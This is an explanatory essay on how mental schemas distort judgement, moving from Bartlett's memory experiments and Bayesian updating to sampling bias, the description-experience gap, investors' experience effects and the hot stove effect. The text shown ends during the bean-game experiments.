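# How schemas become distorted: unrepresentative experience, faulty causal models, primacy, recency and salience

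## What a schema is and how it shapes the reading of evidence

A schema is an organised body of knowledge about a kind of thing, person or event, which people use to interpret new cases. Writing in Nautilus, the psychologist Richard Nisbett contrasts the schema for a fast-food restaurant (plastic, primary colours, many children, so-so food) with the schema for a fancy one (quiet, a large bill, probably a good meal). Someone who walks into an unfamiliar restaurant can tell at a glance from the furniture whether to queue at a counter or wait for a waiter, and can guess how good the food will be before tasting it. That guess is based on earlier restaurants, so it is more likely to be wrong if they were unrepresentative or the diner drew the wrong lesson from them.

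### From Bartlett to *Human Inference*

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett brought the idea into the study of memory in his book *Remembering* (1932), which defined a schema as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". In his best-known experiment, students, colleagues and other residents of Cambridge read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", twice. They wrote it out from memory about fifteen minutes later and again at lengthening intervals, in one case after ten years. In the story, a young man joins a war party travelling by canoe. He hears that he has been wounded but feels nothing, and concludes that his companions are ghosts. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies. Bartlett chose the story because its order would not be obvious to an educated English reader.

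Bartlett's readers changed the story in ways that made more sense to them. *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) describes the most common changes: seal hunting became fishing, canoes became boats, and the young man's excuse about having no arrows dropped out. One reader, puzzled by a wounded man who felt nothing, decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, and then the story made more sense. At least one other turned the black thing into the dying man's soul. Bartlett called this rationalization and noticed that readers often did it without being aware of it.

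Several later attempts to repeat the experiment failed, and some psychologists came to doubt the original result. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely, testing people after fifteen minutes, a week and, for those they could still reach, six months. Like Bartlett, they found that people forgot much of the story and that the share of distorted material grew with the delay. Memory still has value as a record, and textbook accounts have sometimes overstated its unreliability. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out that Bartlett himself reported some impressively detailed and accurate recall and tried to explain it within his theory.

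Bartlett's theory had little success for forty years. American psychologists of the 1930s mostly explained behaviour by links between simple stimuli and simple responses, which left no room for a large unconscious structure. Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, record that even Bartlett's leading students considered the theory a total failure by the time he died. In 1975, researchers in artificial intelligence, linguistics, the study of movement and cognitive psychology all published versions of it. Brewer and Nakamura attribute the timing to a paper by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, which many of these researchers had read in draft.

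Minsky's "frame", a type of schema, has fixed parts and open slots. Each slot accepts only certain kinds of filler and has a default value, which stands unless something in the situation replaces it. A frame for rooms has a slot for the ceiling, with plaster as a likely default. This would explain why a person walking into a room with no ceiling is startled, and why someone who never looked up might later report having seen a plaster ceiling.

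Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross extended the idea from memory to judgement in *Human Inference* (1980). They portrayed ordinary people as intuitive scientists, gifted and generally successful, who nonetheless make particular kinds of mistake when they try to understand, predict and control social events. Some mistakes come from neglecting the statistical principles that scientists use, others from applying a simple strategy to problems it doesn't suit. Schemas matter to both, since people interpret data through what they already know. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) softened this picture in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, arguing that people do use rough equivalents of statistical principles, and do so more readily when they can see how a sample arose and where chance played a part.

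### What people do with a schema

Interpretation begins very early. Bartlett showed people designs for between a fifteenth and a quarter of a second and asked them to draw what they had seen. Many named the design at once, and when it was moderately complex, the name affected how they drew it. One person took a figure for a pick-axe and drew it with pointed prongs. Another took the same figure for a turf-cutter and drew it with a rounded blade, and several who called it an anchor enlarged the ring at the top. When shown a picture of a gate with a nearly illegible sign beside it, four in five people read the sign as a warning to trespassers. Inkblots left even more room for interpretation. Wagoner describes one blot in which a clergyman saw scenes of King Nebuchadnezzar and a physiologist saw part of the digestive system.

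Schemas affect judgements of people in the same way, with more at stake. Nisbett describes a study in which Princeton students watched a video of a fourth-grader named Hannah. Half saw her presented as the child of professional parents in comfortable surroundings, and half as a working-class child in a run-down neighbourhood. Both groups then watched her answer 25 school questions, getting some hard ones right and missing some easy ones. Students who had seen the comfortable surroundings expected her to do better than her classmates, and the others expected her to do worse.

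Expectation guides attention towards what usually matters in a situation, but a violated expectation attracts attention too. Lew and Howe describe studies in which people remembered items irrelevant to a schema better and were more prone to falsely recall items that fitted it. Spens and Burgess (2024) offer a possible explanation in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*. Their computer model stores the surprising parts of an event in detail and regenerates the predictable parts from general knowledge. In their example of an unfamiliar animal in a forest, the animal needs a detailed record, but the trees can mostly be regenerated from the forest schema.

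In 1981, William Brewer and James Treyens tested recall using an ordinary-looking academic office. They left 30 people alone in it, one at a time, for 35 seconds, on the pretext that the experimenter had to check on something. They then took each person to another room and asked for a written list of everything in the office. Twenty-nine people listed a chair and a desk, but only eight listed a skull that had been there. Nine listed books, although the office had none.

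Nearly a third of these people remembered something they could not have seen, because offices of that kind normally contain it. The other 21 did not make the mistake, although the test was hard. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) object that studies of this sort remove the item people most expect, which makes prior knowledge look more harmful than it is. In most academic offices, a person who filled a gap in memory with "books" would be right.

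Schemas cannot account for all of recall. Brewer and Nakamura argue that if people rebuilt every memory from general knowledge alone, nobody could remember that the typewriter in an office was an Underwood or that one of the chairs was plastic. Bartlett's readers also remembered occasional striking details of the story, which his official theory could not explain. Most later theorists therefore hold that people recall an event by combining some specific record of it with a schema that fills in the rest.

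These steps form a cycle. A person meets some cases, notices part of each, interprets that part and stores the result in the schema, which then guides which cases the person meets next. Someone who has decided that bright plastic restaurants serve bad food will eat elsewhere and seldom find out if they are wrong. An error can enter at any step and carry through to later steps, and no step compares the schema with the whole population of restaurants.

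In *The Development, Perseverance, and Change of Naive Theories* (1998), Craig Anderson and James Lindsay use one framework to examine how people form naive theories, what changes them, and why they persist. A naive theory is a schema that includes a causal explanation and that a person has formed without formal study. For example, the belief that cheap restaurants serve bad food is a schema. It becomes a naive theory when a diner adds that low prices force the cook to buy poor ingredients, which lets the diner predict what would happen if prices rose. Naive theories sometimes persist even after people learn that the original evidence was false. Anderson, Lepper and Ross had studied this effect, called belief perseverance, experimentally in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980).

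Researchers have found naive theories in most areas of everyday knowledge. According to the entry on intuitive theories in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these theories tend to cover a limited domain, leave large gaps that their holders rarely notice, and misrepresent some part of reality. For instance, many people think a moving object contains a force that gradually runs down, but under Newton's laws the object slows only if an outside force acts on it. Training doesn't entirely remove these intuitions. Professional astronomers take longer to verify a statement about orbits when it conflicts with the intuition that everything circles the earth.

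### What the evidence warrants

Critics have called the word "schema" vague for as long as psychologists have used it. Brewer and Nakamura found that theorists of the 1970s and early 1980s disagreed about what a schema was. One placed it in the nervous system, another treated it as a convenient fiction for organising data, and several did not commit themselves. A more damaging complaint is that details that don't fit a schema are sometimes forgotten and sometimes remembered especially well, and a theory that can't predict when each will happen explains neither. Forty years later, Spens and Burgess still note conflicting definitions in the literature. Their solution is to treat a schema as a set of prior probabilities, or expectations about what a given kind of situation is likely to contain.

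That reading is useful because it connects schemas to a standard for error. To call a belief distorted, we need to know what the evidence would have justified. The usual standard is Bayesian updating, which means changing a belief in proportion to how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than its rivals do.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

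Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two urns. The first holds 70% red balls and 30% blue, and the second holds 30% red and 70% blue. The person repeatedly draws a ball, shows it to an observer who doesn't know which urn was chosen, and puts it back. The odds that it is the first urn start at 1, since the urns are equally likely. A red ball has a probability of 0.7 if it is the first urn and 0.3 if it is the second, so each red multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each blue multiplies them by 3/7. After red, red, blue, the odds are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, which is a 70% probability that it is the first urn.

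The same three balls in another order take the observer's opinion through different values on the way to the same place:

| Order of draws | After one ball | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red, blue | 70% | 84% | 70% |
| Red, blue, red | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Blue, red, red | 30% | 50% | 70% |

This is because multiplication gives the same product in any order. An observer who ends up surer of the first urn when the reds come early, or when they come late, has given some of the balls too much weight.

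But the result assumes that all three balls come from the same urn. Suppose instead that before each of the second and third draws there is a one-in-five chance that somebody swaps the urn for the other one, and that the observer wants to know which urn is on the table at the end. Recent balls now carry more information than old ones. The correct probability falls to about 47% after red, red, blue and rises to about 74% after blue, red, red. Whether a person is wrong to favour late evidence therefore depends partly on whether what they are judging changes over time.

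The calculation also assumes that the balls come from one of the two urns. If they come from a third urn that nobody has considered, the model is misspecified, meaning that it excludes the true process, and the observer will not find the right urn however many balls are drawn.

Applying Bayes' rule requires expectations, in the form of prior odds, and these have the most influence when the evidence is ambiguous. An observer who is 70% sure of the first urn, and who then glimpses a ball in light too poor to make out the colour, should stay at 70%. If the observer saw the ball as red only because they expected red, and moved up to 84% as a result, they would be using the same expectation twice, once as a prior and once as if it were new evidence. The students watching Hannah could have made this mistake, but a difference between the two groups' ratings isn't enough to show that they did. Correct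 use of Bayes' rule would also produce some difference, provided that social class really does predict school results.

### False schemas and unusual cases

Nisbett argues that a viewer who knows Hannah's class is more likely to judge her correctly than one who doesn't. But he also points out that people will expect and demand less of a working-class child, and will rate the same performance lower. A schema that is accurate about a group can therefore still harm a member who is unlike the rest.

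So a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that a schema is distorted. A person who knows that an urn is 70% red, and bets on red every time, will lose about three bets in ten even though their belief is correct. Much the same happened to the nine people who remembered books in Brewer and Treyens's office. Their schema was true of academic offices, but it misled them about this one because the experimenters had arranged it to be unusual.

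Xu and Huan (2026), in *Aging Weakens Memory for Schema-Deviant Objects*, deliberately produced errors of this kind. They showed 26 young and 29 older adults part of an object, such as a pair of rabbit's ears, and then the whole object. This was either a rabbit, a magician's hat with rabbit's ears, which is odd but makes sense, or a tiger with rabbit's ears, which doesn't. When later asked to choose among the three, older adults often picked the rabbit when they had seen the hat or the tiger, while young adults rarely did. The older adults were right that such ears normally belong to rabbits, but they had trouble remembering the exception.

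Perhaps no memory of limited size can avoid this trade. Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, treat remembering as compression, in which the brain saves space by storing an experience in terms of what it already knows about how the world usually works. In their main example, experience of real chess games should help a player reconstruct a position from a real game after seeing it for a few seconds. It should not help with randomly placed pieces, because a code tuned to one kind of material is worse at encoding another. On this account, the schema produces both the accuracy and the distortions, so a person who gave it up to avoid the distortions would also lose the accuracy.

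A false schema, by contrast, misdescribes typical cases, so it keeps producing errors for as long as someone relies on it. Someone who had never been in an academic's office before, and who correctly remembered that Brewer and Treyens's room held a skull and no books, might conclude that academics keep skulls and don't keep books. Their schema would be less accurate than that of the nine participants who wrongly remembered seeing books, even though they remembered the room better.

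## Small and unrepresentative personal experience

The visitor who took Brewer and Treyens's room for a typical academic office had seen only one office, and psychologists had furnished it to be unusual. The small sample and the unrepresentative sample are separate problems. Seeing forty offices picked at random would soon show the visitor that the skull was unusual, but if the same psychologists had furnished all forty, the visitor would become more certain that academics keep skulls in their offices.

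Sampling error is the part of the problem that comes from chance, and it tends to shrink as cases accumulate. Selection bias comes from the way cases reach a person. What people experience depends on where they live, what work they do, whom they spend time with and when they are alive. More cases from the same source do not reduce this bias.

Suppose 30% of the people in a town are unfriendly, and a newcomer meets three residents at random. The chance that exactly two are unfriendly is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 18.9%, and the chance that all three are is 0.3³, or 2.7%. About 22% of such newcomers therefore meet an unfriendly majority and start out with the wrong idea of the town, even though they judged each person correctly. Where a newcomer meets people can also make their experience unrepresentative. If they work at a shop's returns counter, for example, 60% of the customers they meet might be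 unfriendly because something they bought has just broken.

| People met | Chance of an unfriendly majority, meeting people at random | Chance of an unfriendly majority, at the returns counter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 31 | 1% | 87% |

Observing rare events takes even larger samples. An event with a 5% chance of happening on each occasion has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of not happening in ten occasions. It takes 59 occasions to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

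Cases observed close together also provide less evidence than the same number spread over time. Nisbett and colleagues report that one of them long thought people exaggerated how much it rains in England, because it had drizzled only twice during a ten-day stay in London. Ten consecutive days share a season and often a weather system, so they are likely to be less representative of English weather than ten days spread over several years.

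### Reading a sample without asking where it came from

In *Beware of samples!* (2000), the psychologist Klaus Fiedler built a theory of judgement around how samples are selected. People cannot directly observe how honest a colleague is or how risky a treatment is, so they infer it from samples drawn from the world or from their own memories. Whatever is nearby, stands out or happens to have their attention is more likely to enter the sample. Fiedler argued that people cannot notice this bias and correct for it, so it carries over into their judgements.

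This differs from the usual explanation of a biased judgement, which takes the information as given and looks for a fault in the reasoning. *Information Sampling and Adaptive Cognition*, which Fiedler edited with Peter Juslin, proposes starting from the opposite assumption, that people usually reason soundly and the errors come from the information they use. In *Sampling in Judgment and Decision Making*, Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell apply the same idea to professionals. A teacher's assessment of a pupil depends mainly on the quality of the cases the teacher has seen, and can be wrong even if the teacher remembers and weighs those cases perfectly.

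In medical screening, for example, suppose that ten of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and that the test is positive for eight of those ten and for 95 of the other 990. Only eight of the 103 women who test positive, or about 8%, have cancer. Someone might learn about the test by reading the records of 100 women with cancer and 100 without. This is a sensible way to learn about cancer, since 100 records picked at random would contain only about one case. But the reader will see about 80 positive results in the first group and about 10 in the second, and may conclude that a positive result means cancer nearly nine times in ten.

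Fiedler calls this criterion sampling, because the reader picked the records by the outcome to be predicted. Picking them by test result would be predictor sampling, and would give roughly the right answer. Fiedler and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a card file. People who searched it by diagnosis drew far too many cancer cases and greatly overestimated the risk of cancer after a positive test, while those who searched by test result estimated it much more accurately.

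The reader of the two drawers could have corrected the estimate by counting each record from the drawer of women without cancer 99 times, because these women are 99 times as common as women with cancer. The 9.6 expected false alarms then become about 950, and 80 of the roughly 1,030 positive results are correct, which is again about 8%. This takes only one multiplication, but the reader has to think of it and know the number 99. Outside the laboratory, knowing the right number is often harder than thinking of the correction. The clerk at the returns counter may well suspect that the customers are in a worse mood than their neighbours but have no idea how much worse.

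Robin Hogarth, who studied how people acquire intuitions, distinguished kind learning environments from wicked ones. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful, prompt and accurate, and the cases a person learns from resemble the ones they will later judge. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or misleading, or the cases differ. The same experience can be kind for one purpose and wicked for another. For example, six months at the returns counter prepares someone well for the next customer there but poorly for choosing a neighbourhood.

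Job interviews are a poor setting for learning to judge people, for more than one reason. Nisbett and colleagues cite Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth's observation that interviewers may never discover the talent of the people they turn away. They also report Daniel Kahneman's suggestion that a short meeting with someone feels like a complete miniature of that person, when it is only a sample of how they behave. The interviewer can't tell from the meeting that a different topic might have come up, or that the candidate seemed dull because they were trying to look dignified.

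### Rare events in small samples

Parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Their doctor knows the same figure and has also vaccinated many children. If the doctor has vaccinated 1,000, there is a 93% chance that none of them had a seizure. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues use this example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) to ask whether people treat a rare event differently when they learn about it from experience.

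They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read a description of each gamble, with its prizes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons. Each press showed one outcome, drawn at random, and cost nothing. Students could press as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money. These are four of the six problems, with the percentage who chose the gamble named first:

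| Choice | Read a description | Drew their own samples |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, or 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or losing 3 for sure | 36% | 72% |

The students who drew samples chose as if the rare outcome mattered less, whether it was a big prize, a big loss or going home with nothing. This did not always hurt them. In the first problem most of them took the gamble, which pays 3.2 on average, slightly more than the sure 3, but in the second problem most of them turned down a gamble with the same average payoff.

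This was in large part because the students stopped drawing early. The median student drew 15 times, about seven times from each button. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32. Across the six problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

Small samples represent rare events accurately on average. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% outcome, their observed frequencies average 10%. But Hertwig and colleagues calculate that 392 of them will see the outcome once or never, 285 will see it exactly twice, and 323 will see it more than twice. More people see it too rarely than too often, but those who see it too often are, on average, further from the expected two occurrences, which keeps the group average at 10%. A majority can therefore underrate a risk even though the group as a whole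 has seen it as often as it should.

The students' choices also followed what they had seen. When the rare outcome was a prize, they chose the gamble 23% of the time if they had seen the prize less often than expected, and 58% of the time if they had seen it at least as often as expected. Late draws predicted their choices better than early ones, which also reduces the influence of rare outcomes, since a rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few draws.

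*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people, far more than the original experiment. Choices based on description and choices based on experience differed by an average of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. The difference was about 20 points when one option was safe. When both options were risky, it was much smaller, and almost zero on one of the two measures. The original experiment mostly set a gamble against a sure thing, so it makes the effect seem more general than it is.

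In the studies that let people decide when to stop drawing, the median number of draws was 20, and in 36% of cases the person missed at least one possible outcome. Small samples also make choices look easier than they are. In the samples people drew, the poorer option typically paid about 40% less than the better one, compared with about 19% less in the described problems. People may stop so soon partly because one option usually looks clearly better by then.

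Sampling error is the largest cause Wulff and colleagues identified for why people underweight rare events, but it cannot be the only one. The gap remained when researchers made everyone draw 100 times or fixed the draws to match the true probabilities. It ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points across these experiments and averaged 14.8. Wulff and colleagues also picked out cases in which a person's sample happened to come within a tenth of the true probability. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough such cases.

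One of their results fits Fiedler's view particularly well. People chose the option with the better average in their sample 66% of the time when they had seen every possible outcome, and 89% of the time when they had missed an outcome. The difference is partly because an incomplete sample tends to make one option look far better, but it does mean that people rarely allowed for an outcome they hadn't seen.

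These experiments are close to what Hogarth calls a kind learning environment. The computer drew every outcome at random from the gamble the student would later play and showed each one immediately. The students still missed a lot about the gambles, simply because they stopped after fifteen draws.

### A lifetime as a sample of economic history

Everyone's first-hand knowledge of the economy comes from one unbroken run of years. The run gets longer as they age, but it never includes anything from before they were born. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel asked whether this matters for investors in *Depression Babies* (2011), named after the generation that grew up in the 1930s. They used the Survey of Consumer Finances, an American household survey, with data from 1960 to 2007. For each household they calculated an average of the stock market returns its head had lived through:

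experienced return = Σ w(k) × R(k)

w(k) = (age − k)^λ / Σ (age − j)^λ

Here R(k) is the market's return k years before the survey, w(k) is the weight on that year, and both sums run from last year back to the person's birth. The number λ sets how the weights change over a lifetime. If λ is zero, every year counts equally. If it is positive, recent years count more, and if it is negative, childhood counts more. Malmendier and Nagel estimated λ from the data and found that it was positive.

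If λ is 1, for example, last year's weight is 2 divided by the person's age, which is 6.7% for someone of 30 and 2.9% for someone of 70. A crash last year therefore lowers the younger person's average more than twice as much, because the older person's average includes 40 more years.

People who had lived through low stock returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were less likely to own stocks, and those who owned any put a smaller share of their liquid savings into them. They were also more pessimistic about future returns. People who had lived through low bond returns were less likely to own bonds.

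Such a pattern could also arise because older people are more cautious, or because everyone is cautious in a bad year, but *Depression Babies* controls for age, survey year and household characteristics. It is harder to rule out that a slump permanently changes people's circumstances, through lost savings or a worse career, and Malmendier (2021) accepts in *Experience Effects in Finance* that this is difficult to control for perfectly. The best evidence against this explanation is that bad years for stocks or bonds put people off that investment but not the other. People who were merely poorer, or more timid in general, would have avoided both.

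Ignorance of the historical record seems unlikely to fully explain people's reliance on personal experience either. Few people know the official inflation figures better than the members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Yet Malmendier describes research finding that their forecasts lean towards the inflation they have personally lived through.

Not all of this is clearly error. Someone who avoids stocks because they hate losing money is acting on a preference, which can't be false. But pessimism about future returns is a belief, and Malmendier notes that almost every study of these effects includes direct evidence about beliefs. A 30-year-old and a 70-year-old forecasting the same market should give the 1930s the same weight, because both can look up the returns and their birth dates have no bearing on what stocks will do next year. If the economy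 has changed so much that recent years are a better guide, both should discount the 1930s by the same amount.

People born in the same year lived through the same market, and the survey covers only one run of American history. It therefore contains far fewer independent experiences than people, a weakness that statistical controls can't remove. Malmendier also proposes that experience affects beliefs because connections between brain cells strengthen with use. But she calls the step from molecules to beliefs "daring" and acknowledges that a psychological account, in which personal experiences come to mind more easily, fits the same facts.

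The investors and the Haifa students both treated their own sample as if it were the whole population, though their errors ran in opposite directions. The students gave rare events too little weight, while people who had lived through a historic crash seem to have given it too much. A student who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize sees the prize either never or at least one time in seven (14%). Similarly, most people never live through a great depression, and those who do may well expect another.

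### When people do allow for sample size

People do not take every small sample at face value. Nisbett and colleagues imagine a grandparent remarking how baffling it is to have nine grandchildren and not one girl. The remark sounds reasonable, and the probability of nine boys is about one in 512. It would sound odd from someone with three grandchildren, because everyone knows that three boys can easily happen by chance (the probability is about one in eight).

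Yet people also overlook sample size in cases that look very similar. Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked whether a hospital with 15 births a day or one with 45 would have more days on which at least 60% of the babies are boys. Most people said both would have the same number. In fact, this happens on about 30% of days at the small hospital and about 12% at the large one.

Nisbett and colleagues thought the difference depended on whether people could see chance at work and whether they expected the cases to vary. They asked 46 students to imagine exploring an island and finding one, three or twenty examples of something new. Most students guessed that all of an unknown element would conduct electricity after being told of a single sample that did. They were just as ready to generalise from one brown-skinned member of a tribe to the whole tribe. But they were more cautious about weight, and twenty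 obese tribesmen persuaded them of much more than one did. Their caution was sensible, since samples of an element are all alike in ways that people are not.

People also use a schema to decide how much evidence they need, and that schema may be wrong. George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a man choosing, for example, between rock and classical music, and asked how many of 100 others would make the same choice. Students generalised more from one man when they believed he went to the other university. They knew how varied their own classmates were and assumed more uniformity elsewhere. Someone who believes that outsiders are all alike will accept a false generalisation about them from very few cases, and may see no reason to look for more.

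Making the role of chance obvious can make people more cautious about a small sample, even when chance has made the sample more representative. In another experiment, students read about David, who has to choose between a small college and a large university. His friends at the college love it and his friends at the university complain, but after spending a day at each he prefers the university. Of the students who read this version, 74% told him to follow his own impression. In a second version, David picks what to see on each campus by dropping a pencil on a list, and only 56% said the same. Picking at random makes his visit better evidence because it removes some of the selection bias, but it lowered the students' trust in the visit by reminding them how little of each campus he had seen. When other students compared the two versions directly, they generally rated the random visit as better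 evidence.

Subject matter also makes a large difference. Christopher Jepson and two of the same colleagues found statistical reasoning in 41% of answers about measurable things, such as sporting ability, but in only 12% of answers about matters of taste, such as which course a student would enjoy. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because it isn't obvious that other students' ratings should settle a question of taste, and Nisbett and colleagues concede that other statisticians might disagree with them on this. Familiarity may also matter. When people were asked why players who shine at tryouts are usually less impressive later, 56% of those who had played team sports chose the explanation that the tryout was an unusually good day, compared with 35% of those who hadn't. When the question was about actors and auditions, the figures were 59% for people with acting experience and 29% for those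 without, although only 17 people had acting experience.

Formal training has a stronger effect. Nisbett and colleagues describe a problem in which a diner has a superb first meal at a restaurant and a disappointing second one. Students without statistical training almost never suggested that the first meal might have been luck, unless they were told that the diner had chosen from the menu at random. More than 80% of scientists with doctorates suggested it with or without that detail. Scientists differ from students in other ways, but an introductory statistics course also improved answers to three of five questions about sport in a telephone survey that didn't mention the course.

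Ralph Hertwig has since argued that psychologists' gloomier conclusions are partly due to their methods. Lejarraga and Hertwig reviewed decades of experiments and found that the research programme that portrayed people as poor statisticians had also largely replaced learning from experience during the task with written problems. In *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, Schulze and Hertwig raise the related puzzle of why babies seem surprisingly good at statistical inference while adults often do badly at it.

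Most of this more encouraging evidence shows people allowing for sampling error, meaning chance and the number of cases. That is easier than allowing for how the cases were selected, though people sometimes do that too. Nisbett and colleagues quote a newspaper article about the musky, a fish that prefers deep water even though anglers catch most of theirs in the shallows. The writer explained that hardly anyone fishes for them in deep water.

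## Avoidance that prevents a wrong belief from being corrected

If anglers think musky live in the shallows, they fish there, so they seldom catch the fish that would prove them wrong. Where people live and work can bias their experience, but so can their choices, which depend on what they already believe.

Suppose a diner tries two equally ordinary restaurants, the Anchor and the Bell. By luck, the Anchor serves a superb first meal and the Bell a poor one, so the diner overrates the Anchor and underrates the Bell by the same amount. They go back to the Anchor, have several ordinary meals and lower their opinion to about the right level. They don't go back to the Bell, so they continue to underrate it.

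Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

### How giving up early lowers an average

This can happen even if the diner still goes back to the Bell, but less often, as Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In his example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws ten more if their average is positive and only one more otherwise, then takes the unweighted average of all the draws.

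| Start | Average of first two draws | Further draws | Expected final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky half of learners | 0.564 | 10 | 0.094 |
| Unlucky half of learners | −0.564 | 1 | −0.376 |

The further draws average 0, the true mean, so they move the estimate towards it. After a lucky start, the first two draws make up only 2/12 of the final sample, so most of their effect disappears. After an unlucky start, they make up 2/3 of it. The average estimate across both groups is therefore −0.141, even though every learner has averaged the payoffs correctly. About 37% of learners with a lucky start end up below zero, while only about 20% of those with an unlucky start end up above it. Denrell puts the share of all learners who end below zero at 58.7%.

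The general formula for this kind of rule, when the true mean is 0, is:

expected final average = −[σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k / 2σ²)

Here k is the number of first draws, h is the number of further draws after a high start, and l is the number after a low start. The cut-off between high and low is c, and the standard deviation of the payoffs is σ. In the example, k = 2, h = 10, l = 1, c = 0 and σ = 1.

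The bias depends on h − l, the number of extra draws the learner takes after a good first impression compared with a bad one. If the learner draws the same number either way, the bias is zero, and if they draw more after a bad start, it is positive. Noisier payoffs make first impressions more extreme, so raising σ to 5 changes the bias to −0.705. The total sample sizes are (k + l) and (k + h), and larger samples reduce the bias. With 20 first draws instead of two, the bias would be about −0.025. The last term equals 1 when the cut-off is at the true mean and shrinks as the cut-off moves away, because nearly all learners then fall on the same side of it and draw the same number. The √(2π) comes from the equation for the bell curve.

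Denrell also proves that the bias doesn't depend on the bell curve or on a single cut-off. Let w be the share of the final sample made up of first draws. Then:

expected final average = true mean + covariance of w and the first average

If people sample more after a better start, w tends to be high when the first average is low. The covariance between w and the first average is then negative, so the expected result is below the true mean. The same holds for learners who give extra weight to their latest experience.

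Trusting small samples less, as Bayes' rule requires, does not remove the problem. In another of Denrell's examples, the options' true means follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and every learner knows this and updates correctly. The average belief across all learners is then exactly 0, as it should be. Yet under the same sampling rule, 53.4% of learners end up believing that their option is below 0, although only half of the options are. The share rises to 57.7% when the payoffs have a variance of 5 instead of 1.

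Both results can be true because the pessimists have seen less evidence, so their beliefs stay close to 0. The optimists have drawn ten more payoffs, and some of their beliefs have moved far above 0. For example, if six people believe −2 and four believe +3, their average belief is 0. Each of Denrell's Bayesian learners believes what their own evidence warrants, so finding that most people think poorly of something isn't enough to show that they reason badly.

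### When giving up is the best policy

Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, ask what happens if a learner also chooses correctly when to stop. Their learner is a fox that comes across burrows one at a time. The fox gains 1 if it digs up a rabbit, loses 1 if it digs up a badger, and gets 0 if it walks away. Digging gains 0.5 on average in a good environment, where a quarter of burrows hold badgers, and loses 0.5 on average in a bad one, where three quarters do. The two environments are equally common, and the fox doesn't know which one it lives in.

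Each badger multiplies the odds of a bad environment by 3, and each rabbit divides them by 3. After one badger, the fox should be 75% sure that the environment is bad, and its next dig will lose 0.25 on average. It should still dig, because it can profit for a long time if the environment turns out to be good. But once it has met two more badgers than rabbits, it should be 90% sure that the environment is bad. Digging is then no longer worth it, so the fox stops and learns nothing more.

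In a good environment, the chance that badgers ever lead rabbits by one is 1/3, and the chance that they ever lead by two is 1/3 × 1/3, or 11.1%. Meacham and Bergstrom found that the same share of foxes in good environments were wrongly pessimistic after 20 burrows. In bad environments only 0.2% were wrongly optimistic, because optimists keep digging and soon meet more badgers. A more persistent policy would correct some of the pessimists but earn less overall, because foxes in bad environments would lose from the extra digging.

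Real animals usually get some warning, so in a second version the fox can listen at the burrow first. Badgers are much louder than rabbits in a good environment but only a little louder in a bad one. The fox now learns something from the noises even when it walks away, so it can't stay wrong for ever. But 8.8% of foxes in good environments still wrongly thought they were in a bad one, compared with 4.5% who made the opposite mistake.

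Meacham and Bergstrom suggest that something similar may contribute to anxiety disorders. This would explain why excessive anxiety affects a minority of people, since only those with bad luck early on would develop it. They also give the example of someone who decides after a few early failures that they can't sing, and never sings again. However, the model contains no data from patients, and it leaves out that nervousness can itself cause failure, as it does for some students in exams.

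### Experiments with beans, bees and bags

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) had people play a computer game about beans. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles, and eating one either added or removed 10 units of energy. In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each and decided each time whether to eat. They learned a bean's effect only if they ate it. Afterwards they correctly identified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones.

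To test whether bad outcomes are simply more memorable, Fazio and colleagues told about half of another 208 students what each rejected bean would have done. These students learned good and bad beans equally well, while the others again learned the bad ones better. If bad outcomes were simply more memorable, both groups should have shown the difference. But students in both groups tended to call new beans bad when they resembled good and bad ones equally, so avoidance doesn't explain everything.

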